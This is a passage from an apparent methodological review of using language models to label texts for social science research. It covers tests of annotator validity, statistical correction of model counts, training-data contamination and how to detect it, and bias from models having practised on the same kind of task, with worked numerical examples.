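The length of the texts probably contributed. Half ran to more than 650 words, and the models produced more false positives on longer texts. The prompts also gave only a short description of each feature, and all seven models are well behind the current ones. A newer model with a proper codebook might close the gap. But researchers can't assume that agreement with human coders on manifestos and news reports will carry over to unfamiliar material.

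### Deciding whether a model can replace a coder

A researcher can use statistical methods to establish that a model's labels are good enough for a study without settling whether the model understands the category.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model represents a group of human annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

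Suppose three research assistants and a model have labelled the same 100 texts. To compare the model with one of the assistants, Ana, we count how many of the other two assistants agreed with each of them on each text. Whichever has more matches wins the text, and a tie counts as a success for both. If Ana and the model tie on 80 texts, the model wins 8, and Ana wins 12, then the model did at least as well as Ana on 88% of texts, and Ana did at least as well as the model on 92%.

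Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test subtracts a margin from Ana's figure. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In symbols, the model beats Ana if the data let us reject the hypothesis

ρ_model ≤ ρ_Ana − ε

where each ρ is one of the two success rates and ε is the margin. With the margin for trained annotators, the model's 88% is significantly above 92 − 15 = 77% (p is about 0.008), so the model wins. With the margin for crowd workers, the threshold is 82% and the result isn't significant (p is about 0.09). The researcher repeats this for the other two assistants, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

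A model can therefore pass the test while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, so passing doesn't mean it is better than a human. Accepting a slightly worse model is reasonable if the aim is to save money.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. Success also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, for instance, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

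Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model gets a perfect score if it always predicts the annotators' majority vote, however it arrives at the prediction. A model that follows a cue will do well if the cue usually matches the majority vote. A model that has memorised the labels will do even better, and they list contamination as a limitation of their experiments. If most annotators misread the codebook in the same way, the model with the best possible score will repeat their mistakes.

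### Correcting the model's count

Researchers often need only an accurate overall figure, such as the share of news reports that describe a protest, even if some individual labels are wrong. They can then measure the model's average error and subtract it. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) recommend a method for this called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 reports as protests. Experts then label a random 500 of the 10,000 by hand. In this sample, the model labels 155 reports as protests and the experts label 125. The model wrongly labelled 40 reports as protests and missed 10 real ones, so it overcounted by 30 reports, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the whole collection is 30 − 6 = 24%.

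The formula for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²_f / N + σ²_(f−Y) / n)

Here N is the number of reports the model labelled and n the number that experts labelled. The first variance is that of the model's labels, and the second is that of the model's errors. In the example the margin is about 2.9 points:

| | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
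| Expert labels alone | 25% | ± 3.8 points |
| Model labels, corrected | 24% | ± 2.9 points |

The first row is the misleading one because its estimate is precise but wrong. The margin of error is tiny with 10,000 labels, but it doesn't include the model's errors.

The correction works whatever method the model uses. A random sample shows how far the model overcounts on average in the whole collection, and subtracting that amount removes the error whether it came from surface cues, memorised labels or a misread definition. A better model makes the corrected estimate more precise. If the researcher replaced the model with coin tosses, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin would be about 5.9 points, which is worse than using the expert labels alone.

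A successful correction is no evidence that the model understands anything. It fixes the total but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a researcher who reads all the reports labeled as protests will still find many that aren't. Each new collection also needs a new random sample. If the experts work from an incomplete definition, they will bias the result, and correcting the model can't fix that.

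Halterman and Keith assume that every text has one correct label, which leaves out texts like the Maldives speech. To account for these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a category's share as a range. If 20% of texts clearly belong to a category and another 5% are ambiguous, the true share lies between 20% and 25%. They estimate how many texts are ambiguous by checking a random sample by hand and using disagreement between models to help estimate the rest.

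### Uncorrected labels and wrong conclusions

Even a very accurate model can produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and exactly 20% of each party's sentences contain economic promises. A model labels the first party's sentences perfectly but wrongly finds promises in another 4% of the second party's. It is right on 98% of all the sentences, but the researcher will find a statistically significant difference between the parties that doesn't exist. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model's errors differ between the parties, which is what matters for this comparison.

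In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They checked whether each conclusion matched the one from the reference labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the strongest models tested, and half were wrong with small models.

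Missed effects were more common than invented ones. The risk varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. It was highest for results close to the usual significance threshold, where nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong. Many of those findings were already fragile, so the 31% figure is not the chance that a large, obvious effect is false. Current models would probably do better, since more capable models in the study made fewer such errors.

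Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. This is evidence against treating high human agreement as a sign that a task is safe to hand to a model. They also found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result, so a researcher could report a false effect through dishonesty or bad luck.

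Correction methods similar to prediction-powered inference brought false positives down to the expected rate, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, because an accurate margin of error is often too wide to detect a small difference. Researchers using only 100 human labels would have had a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction.

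## Test texts and labels in the training data

If a language model's training data contained the test texts and their labels, the model could get a high score by remembering the answer key, as the imaginary coder Ruth did. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on trillions of words, many of them from the web, where researchers also publish datasets. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) considers leaks at three stages: the first training on huge amounts of text, later fine-tuning on smaller selected datasets, and the period after release. It also notes that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. One reason is that several different things can leak.

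### What can leak

| What the training data contained | Example | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | A news report on the newspaper's website | Process a familiar text more easily, but not repeat a label |
| The text with its label | A row of the published dataset, with the report and "riot" | Repeat the label |
| The codebook and its worked examples | The project's coding manual | Apply the definition even if the prompt omits it, and repeat the labels of the examples |
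| A paraphrase | Another newspaper's account of the same clash | Repeat the label if the paraphrase came with one |

A model can answer without working out whether a text fits the category only if the training data contains a labelled copy of the text, exact or paraphrased. But even if the dataset never leaked, a text can appear with a hint about its label. A film review on the web often appears next to a star rating, and a newspaper headline may use the word "riot" when the report below it never does.

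A leaked codebook distorts the score less, because a model that has learned the definition can apply it to new texts. But the score would not show that the model uses the definition in the prompt, and the model might keep applying the published version after the researcher revises it. Labelled paraphrases can also lead a model to the wrong label. The edited gambling-den report, in which the mob attacks a rival gang, is almost a paraphrase of the original but needs a different label.

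Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, also classify information about the dataset as a whole as a kind of leak. If an article mentions that 70% of the texts in a sentiment dataset are neutral, a model trained on it could answer "neutral" whenever it is unsure. This would raise its accuracy even if it remembered none of the texts.

Training data probably often includes texts from annotation datasets without their labels. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 11.0% of the test sentences in SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, appear word for word in C4, a large public collection of web text. It found no sign that labelled copies had entered C4 from datasets posted online. The matching sentences may not have come from SST-2, since texts of this kind occur naturally on the web, as *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) points out. *From Specialization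 to Generalization* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on hate-speech datasets, considers text leaks highly likely because most of the posts came from public social media, but it finds label leaks harder to assess.

Some researchers are more confident that models haven't trained on the labels. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) accepts that models may have trained on the posts in its replication datasets, but says they can't have seen the labels. As a precaution, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) used only datasets from password-protected archives. A password keeps out web crawlers, but it doesn't stop a researcher from pasting labelled examples into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

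*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) raised the worry that test data could leak into a model's training data. After another team had tested ChatGPT on identifying a text's stance, newer versions did better on the same task. OpenAI might have trained on the earlier team's queries, or the model might have improved for other reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The same kind of leak can occur within a prompt if an example text is also in the test set, so Fang and colleagues advise keeping reference labels out of both prompt examples and training data.

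### How much a leak can raise a score

Suppose a model's training data contained 30% of the items in a test set, with their labels. The model labels 98% of those items correctly and 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 75% = 29.4% + 52.5% = 81.9%

If human coders reach 80% on the same test, the model appears to match them. On new texts it would be right only 75% of the time, five points below the human benchmark. In this example, a leak of about 22% of the test items would be enough to raise the model's score to 80%, because (80 − 75) / (98 − 75) = 0.217.

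The 98% is an assumption, and models may remember much less. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving nine small and medium-sized open models extra training on texts related to a benchmark. One benchmark, LIAR2, asks the model to sort short political statements into six categories from "pants on fire" to "true", so guessing gets about 17% right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

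| Added to the training data | Accuracy on LIAR2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| General news, and papers on fake-news detection | 26.5% |
| Papers that cite the dataset | 29.8% |
| Labelled statements from the dataset's training set | 32.2% |
| The test statements with their labels | 45.7% |

The main text describes the fourth condition as a leak of unlabelled benchmark texts, but according to the appendix it used the labelled training set. It therefore measures the benefit of training on the same task. Training on the labelled test statements added another 13.5 points, but the model still got more than half of them wrong. On SST-2, accuracy had little room to improve and rose only from 94.6% to 96.7%.

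Xu and colleagues also propose a correction, which multiplies a model's accuracy by one minus a contamination score. For the same model on SST-2 without any added data, this lowers the accuracy from 94.6% to 30.7%. They take the low figure as a sign that the model would do badly on new reviews, although they don't present such figures as exact. But SST-2 has only two labels, so guessing would get about half right. To do much worse than that on new reviews, the model would have to be systematically wrong, and nothing in the experiment suggests it would be. Researchers need to test a model on items that didn't leak to find out how it would score without the leak.

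Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2 from scratch to compare the effects of leaking test texts with and without their labels (*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*). On SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, the copy with clean training data scored 48.3%, the one that had trained on the test sentences scored 54.9%, and the one that had also trained on the labels scored 51.0%. About 56% of the sentences were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have scored higher than all three. The models were too weak for the task, so the result is weak evidence about models that can do it. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, where each answer is a specific phrase, leaking the answers with the texts helped more than leaking the texts alone.

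### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index of 45.6 terabytes of web text that makes such searches fast. To check an item, the program takes every 50-character stretch that begins at the start of a word and counts how many appear in the indexed text. An item is "clean" if fewer than 20% appear, "dirty" if at least 80% do, and "suspicious" in between.

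The search covered 24 benchmarks, none of which was a text-labelling dataset. In one large collection of filtered web text, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, were dirty.

A language model then sorted the dirty items by what had leaked. Depending on the collection, the question appeared with its answer in the benchmark's own format for 58% to 83% of them, and without the answer for 11% to 30%. Another 1% to 3% were false matches, usually because the question was very short. This second step is essential for annotation data, because finding a public tweet in the training data doesn't show that its label was there too.

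Exact matching also misses text that has been slightly altered. Changing one character in the middle of a 140-character tweet would break more than half of its 50-character stretches, so a tweet that would have been classed as dirty would be classed as suspicious instead. Researchers can search only the data they have, and most developers of leading models don't publish their training data. A general web collection is only a rough substitute.

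### Asking the model to continue a text

Another check is to give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age," from a set of maths problems. If a model receives only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it very likely trained on the problem.

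Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models the first 40% of each post in toxicity datasets and compared the continuation with the real ending. One of their measures was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the real ending has ten words, the model writes eight, and the longest shared series has six, then precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and the F1 is 0.67. They ran the test at two levels of randomness and kept the higher score.

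This test works on closed models because it needs only the model's answers. A long, unusual ending reproduced word for word is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. Partial overlap is weaker evidence, since a model can guess the end of a common insult without having seen the post. A poor continuation doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have trained on the post without being able to recite it, or may refuse to write something hateful. Even a perfect continuation doesn't show that the model memorized the label an annotator gave the post.

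### Testing token probabilities

A language model can also assign probabilities to the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text that someone else wrote. Texts from the training data tend to get higher probabilities, but so do simple, predictable texts that were not in the training data.

A popular method called Min-K% Prob deals with this by looking only at the least likely tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model would not have predicted, while training makes even the odd words in a text more likely. The researcher picks a percentage K, takes the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

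score = (1 / number of selected tokens) × Σ log p(token given the earlier tokens)

Suppose a post has ten tokens and K is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the score is about −5.8. If they have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, the score is about −2.6, which suggests that the post was in the training data. The researcher still has to choose a cut-off, preferably using texts known to be in or out of the training data.

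*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) used a test of this kind to check whether the models had trained on four datasets of social bias. The test found no sign that they had, and the paper concluded that it was extremely unlikely, though it acknowledged that no such method can guarantee this. That conclusion is too strong, because the test often fails to distinguish data a model has trained on from data it hasn't.

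### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence for that failure and proposes a different test, CoDeC. The test measures how a model's confidence in predicting a text changes when another example from the same dataset is placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the example provides information about its style, vocabulary and format, which makes the text easier to predict. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt memorised sequences, so the model often becomes less confident.

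The test has four steps:

1. Measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a text.
2. Put another random text from the same dataset in front of it and measure again, counting only the tokens of the original text.
3. Subtract the first number from the second.
4. Repeat for the other texts, and report the share for which the difference is negative.

If the extra example lowers confidence on 870 of 1,000 toxic posts, the score is 87%. Even 100 texts give a fairly stable result.

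Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They report AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen dataset from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for a method that adjusts for how easily a file-compression program can shrink the text, 78.5% for Min-K% Prob, and 75.7% for the average token probability.

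The 99.9% figure is probably a little too high. The datasets from the training data were mostly slices of large sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so some of the separation may reflect the type of text. A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained four models on chosen datasets, and the score for the dataset used in training always rose above 90%.

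Nearly all the datasets that the models had trained on scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. Scores in between are ambiguous. Amazon reviews were among the higher-scoring unseen datasets, perhaps because the web contains so many reviews. Highly varied datasets can also score high, because one example reveals little about the next. Collections of social media posts may score high for both reasons. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

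After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that it hadn't trained on. A score of 95% on a toxicity dataset could therefore mean that the model trained on the test posts or only on similar ones. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It fails on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, which scores above 99% on every dataset because it keeps predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat.

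### Paraphrased test items

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data by deleting passages that share a run of words with a benchmark. This misses paraphrases. "A mob beat up officers after a raid on a gambling den" and "Police who had closed an illegal casino came under attack from a crowd" describe the same event but share no two consecutive words. Researchers call such pairs semantic duplicates, and they use the term soft contamination when training data contains semantic duplicates of test items.

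To find out how common benchmark items are in training data, researchers searched the data of Olmo 3, a model whose full training data is public. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists for 1% of the main training data and all of the fine-tuning data with those for the benchmark items. They then used Google's Gemini to classify whether the closest matches were real duplicates, and checked a sample of 190 by hand.

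Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches. So did 76% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. The search found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. One of the fine-tuning datasets also contained exact copies of 70% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. For each benchmark, the second row below shows one kind of paraphrase:

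| Benchmark and training items | Accuracy before | After, on the half with duplicates | After, on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, paraphrases | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, paraphrases | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

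Training on exact copies of the MBPP problems helped almost only on those problems, as expected from memorisation. On MuSR, both kinds of training helped equally on both halves, so the model must have learned something about the type of puzzle. Performance on a similar benchmark of detective stories hardly changed, which suggests that it learned something narrow. Some of the gain may also come from the worked solutions in the training examples, which a stronger model wrote.

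A smaller amount also raised scores. When MuSR paraphrases replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, Olmo 3 scored about 17 points higher on the puzzles that had been paraphrased, and 11 points higher on the rest, than a version without the paraphrases. Two Qwen models showed similar gains.

These benchmarks test reasoning and programming, so the numbers don't apply directly to annotation. News datasets are a good place to look for paraphrases because many outlets rewrite the same agency story. The paraphrases in these experiments came with solutions, but a rewritten news story normally comes without the codebook's label, so it would make the event familiar to a model without showing how the project had coded it.

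### From a leak to a label

All of these methods can miss leaks, and a partial search leaves the score inflated. Suppose the test set in the earlier example has 100 items and a search finds only 15 of the 30 that leaked. The researcher removes those and scores the model on the remaining 85. Its accuracy is

(15 × 98% + 70 × 75%) / 85 = 79.1%

This looks like a clean score, but it is four points higher than the model's accuracy on new texts.

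Finding a leak doesn't prove that it affected the score. *LatestEval* (2023) and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) note that models don't always do better on leaked items than on clean ones. When they do, the leaked items may be easier. For instance, a widely copied news report may describe an unusually clear case.

A model can memorise labels without using them. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, a small early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled film-review sentences, then fine-tuned it to rate sentences on a five-point scale. Before fine-tuning, they measured memorisation by how much better the model filled in missing labels for test sentences it had already seen than for ones it hadn't. After fine-tuning, they measured exploitation by making the same comparison for its ratings.

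With 200 copies of the data, memorisation was 60 percentage points and exploitation was almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was less than 1. The experiment shows that a model can memorise labels that barely affect its ratings, though the exact numbers won't hold for current models, because larger models memorise more.

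The evidence from recent annotation work is limited. Casanova and colleagues found that models which reproduced more of the toxic posts were no more accurate at labelling them, but they tested whether the models remembered the posts, not the labels. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of labels they leaked on purpose. The study of social bias found nothing, but its detector was weak. A model can also label a text from memory when no test items have leaked. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) shows that a model can do this using what it knows about a person with the same name.

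No published study appears to have measured what share of the labels in common political science datasets is in a current model's training data, so the true share could be 0%, 5% or 80% instead of the 30% in the example.

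## Training on the same kind of task

A model can practise a labelling task without seeing any of the test items. *A Unified Causal View of Instruction Tuning* (2024) includes IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews in its training data, and one of its test datasets is SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. The model has therefore had a lot of practice at judging reviews before it is tested on SST-2.

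Task overlap means that a model has trained on the same kind of task it is tested on, which can happen even if none of the test items leaked. Leaked items can also serve as practice for the rest of a test, but remembered labels help only with the items that leaked, so a score that depends on them overstates how well the model will do on new texts. Task overlap can also help with new texts, including ones written after training, so the score may accurately predict how well the model will label them. But it doesn't show that the model worked out the category from the prompt alone.

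### Labelled datasets in instruction tuning

Task overlap often comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good answers. Writing thousands of tasks from scratch is expensive, so developers convert datasets that researchers have already labelled. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) converted 62 public datasets, using about ten templates per dataset to turn the examples into instructions. A few templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying the sentiment of one.

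*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks with an average of about 3,100 examples each. Every task has a definition, examples of right and wrong answers, and explanations, much like an entry in a codebook. The definition may come from the original codebook, because the project encouraged contributors to reuse the instructions given to a dataset's annotators.

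Many of these tasks were probably in the training data for Tülu 3, a set of models whose developers published that data. *DynamixSFT* (2025) reports that the Tülu 3 instruction mixture has about 930,000 examples, including 89,000 from the FLAN v2 collection. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) notes that FLAN v2 contains most of the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, and *The Flan Collection* (2023) gives its full size as 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. If the 89,000 examples were spread evenly across those tasks, Tülu 3 would have been trained on about 48 examples of each.

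Overlap can also begin before instruction tuning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, keeps only the top 10% of the text. Outsiders usually can't tell how many sentiment, stance or toxicity datasets are in a leading model's training data, but it's safest to assume that the model was trained on some examples of such common tasks.

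### Datasets released before and after training

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tried to detect training on the same kind of task by comparing the age of each dataset with that of the model's training data. They tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and early open models such as LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets, which gave 192 model-dataset pairs. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 pairs and newer in 56.

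For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers checked whether the model beat a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets. The researchers also asked the models to write training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had seen such examples before. Fifty-one pairs had a newer dataset and no such sign. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

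To account for the possibility that the newer datasets were harder, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked how well conventional fine-tuned models did on the rest. Release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in those models' accuracy.

This control is useful but incomplete, because a task that is easy to learn from thousands of labelled examples can still be hard to do from a short prompt. The older datasets include film-review sentiment, where the label "positive" conveys most of the definition. The newer ones include metaphors in news headlines and the validity of statements in legal wills. A fine-tuned model can learn from examples what the annotators counted as a metaphor, but a model with only a prompt has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out.

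Even a new test set built to match the old one can be harder. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how researchers recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the new images, although models that did better on the old images still did better on the new ones. ChatGPT may have been less accurate on Gilardi and colleagues' newer tweets for a similar reason.

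Comparing two models on the same datasets avoids part of this problem. The newer of two early GPT-3 versions was more accurate than the older one on datasets from before 2021, but less accurate on later datasets. A general improvement in ability should have helped with both, so Li and Flanigan suspect that the newer version had trained on some of the older datasets. But the result doesn't show whether it had trained on the test items or only on similar ones.

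They also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca, a model built on LLaMA, and found eight examples of the SST-2 task. Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task, but it also gained 24.2 points on the CREPE dataset, for which they found no examples. Learning to follow instructions can evidently raise a score a lot without practice on the task.

The result for the 51 pairs is now mainly of historical interest. Only seven involve the three newest GPT-3 models in the study, and most of the others involve models that were bad at following any instructions. The researchers excluded another five pairs because the newest models could write examples of the task, but a model that understands metaphor can write a metaphorical headline without having trained on the dataset.

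Later models clearly beat the baseline on less familiar tasks. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) turned two databases of US court decisions into 260 labelling tasks, nearly all of them new to machine learning. The most common label was limited to half of each task's examples, so always choosing it could score at most 50%. Without being tuned for these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78% and even the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 59%.

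The court databases are public, so some labels may have leaked. A leak can't explain why most models agreed with Nakamura and colleagues' new labels far better than always choosing the most common label would. But new labels don't rule out task overlap. A model trained on thousands of labelled film reviews will probably do well on a review written yesterday, so comparing old and new texts can miss task overlap entirely.

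### Giving every model the same practice

It's hard to find out which tasks a model has been trained on, so Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed giving every model the same training on a task before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

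The study covered 56 models and two popular benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. Newer models usually have more computing power behind them, so the researchers used a regression to separate its effect from that of a model's age:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

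They then fine-tuned every model on either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems, and measured θ again. To check the method, they deliberately gave some copies of the older models an advantage by fine-tuning only those copies, and then gave all the copies the same further training.

| Comparison | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
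| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The remaining gaps between newer and older models weren't statistically significant, so the newer models' advantage at a given level of computing power came largely from training on the kind of task being tested. Accuracy still rose with computing power.

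Another experiment shows that this practice need not involve the test items. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, without listing the options. Newer models had almost no advantage on this version. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorising the questions can't easily explain this difference, because both formats used the same ones. The newer models were probably just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

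Annotation prompts usually list the permitted labels, which makes them multiple-choice questions too. A newer model may therefore beat an older one at labelling protests partly because it is better at choosing from a list, even if both understand protests equally well.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extends this to more benchmarks. It fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, including SST-2. It used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. Tau is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Much of the disagreement had apparently come from differences in how much the models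 had already trained on each kind of task.

Giving models equal practice requires suitable training data, and the choice of data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model practises on that example, then answers each test question repeatedly and gets a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question. This preparation almost eliminated an average gap of 27 points between a base model and versions tuned for maths. Models trained on a stronger model's answers kept some advantage that practice didn't explain.

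Rewarding a model's most common answer could backfire in annotation. If the model usually labels a rally for a senator "protest", this training would reinforce that label even when it is wrong under the codebook.

### Learning a category or learning a dataset

Research assistants also practise by labelling sample reports, comparing their answers with the project's and learning from their mistakes, and nobody thinks this invalidates their later work. If a person can legitimately learn a category through practice, it's hard to see why practice should disqualify a model.

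Some evidence supports this view. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) found that even the largest models it tested did poorly on a specialised legal category when given instructions similar to the human annotators', but many did well after fine-tuning on labelled examples. In the study of court decisions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a Llama model only on tasks from the appeals courts, and its accuracy on Supreme Court tasks rose by 18.8 points. Memorised answers can't explain this gain, but part of it may have come from learning the question format, and some tasks in the two databases are similar.

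But a research assistant usually practises on the current project's codebook, while a model may have practised on dozens of other projects' codebooks. Such a model is more like an assistant who spent years coding protests under CAMEO and then joins the Crowd Counting Consortium. The experience is valuable, but the assistant might keep leaving out rallies in support of a politician.

Training can also teach a model to copy annotators' mistakes. Suppose a codebook defines toxic posts as those that insult someone, and 8% of posts contain swearing but insult no one. The annotators wrongly label three quarters of these toxic, and make no other mistakes. A model that follows the definition perfectly will disagree with the annotators on 6% of posts. A model that has learned to treat all swearing as toxic, but otherwise follows the definition, will disagree with them on 2%. The worse model would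 still score higher if both were tested on more posts labelled by the same annotators.

The *Lawma* results hint at this kind of specialisation. After training on the court databases, a model with only 135 million parameters scored 77%, almost as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such a small model is unlikely to have understood the law nearly as well. It had probably learned patterns specific to these databases, though some of them may reflect real legal distinctions.

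Olmo 3 improved on story puzzles but not on similar detective stories, which may be a related effect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this "shallow generalization" in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Training on texts that merely resembled the puzzles barely helped. But the evidence that the gains didn't carry over is weak, because the detective stories were so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, while guessing would get about 24%.

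A changed codebook could show which kind of learning has taken place. Imagine two copies of a model, one of which has had extra training on reports coded under CAMEO. Both receive the Consortium's guidelines, under which free, open rallies in support of a politician count as protests. They label 100 ordinary marches and 100 such rallies. The numbers below are invented to show what each explanation predicts:

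| | Marches labelled "protest" | Supportive rallies labelled "protest" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy without the extra training | 90 | 70 |
| Trained copy, if it learned to apply definitions | 97 | 85 |
| Trained copy, if it learned CAMEO's habits | 97 | 20 |

Only the results for the rallies can distinguish the two explanations, and a result between 20 and 85 would suggest that both are partly right. The researcher should also repeat the test with CAMEO's codebook in the prompt, because a model that labels every gathering "protest" would get a perfect score under the Consortium's guidelines. With CAMEO's codebook, a model that applies the codebook's definition should stop labelling the supportive rallies as protests but still label the marches as protests.

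## How the model's own concept fits the researcher's definition

A model can label texts correctly without being trained on the task, because it has already learned from ordinary text what people usually mean by a word such as "toxic". This concept is enough if the researcher means roughly the same thing. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". Researchers studying online games might count it as toxic because it insults another player, but researchers studying hate speech wouldn't, because it doesn't attack anyone's identity.

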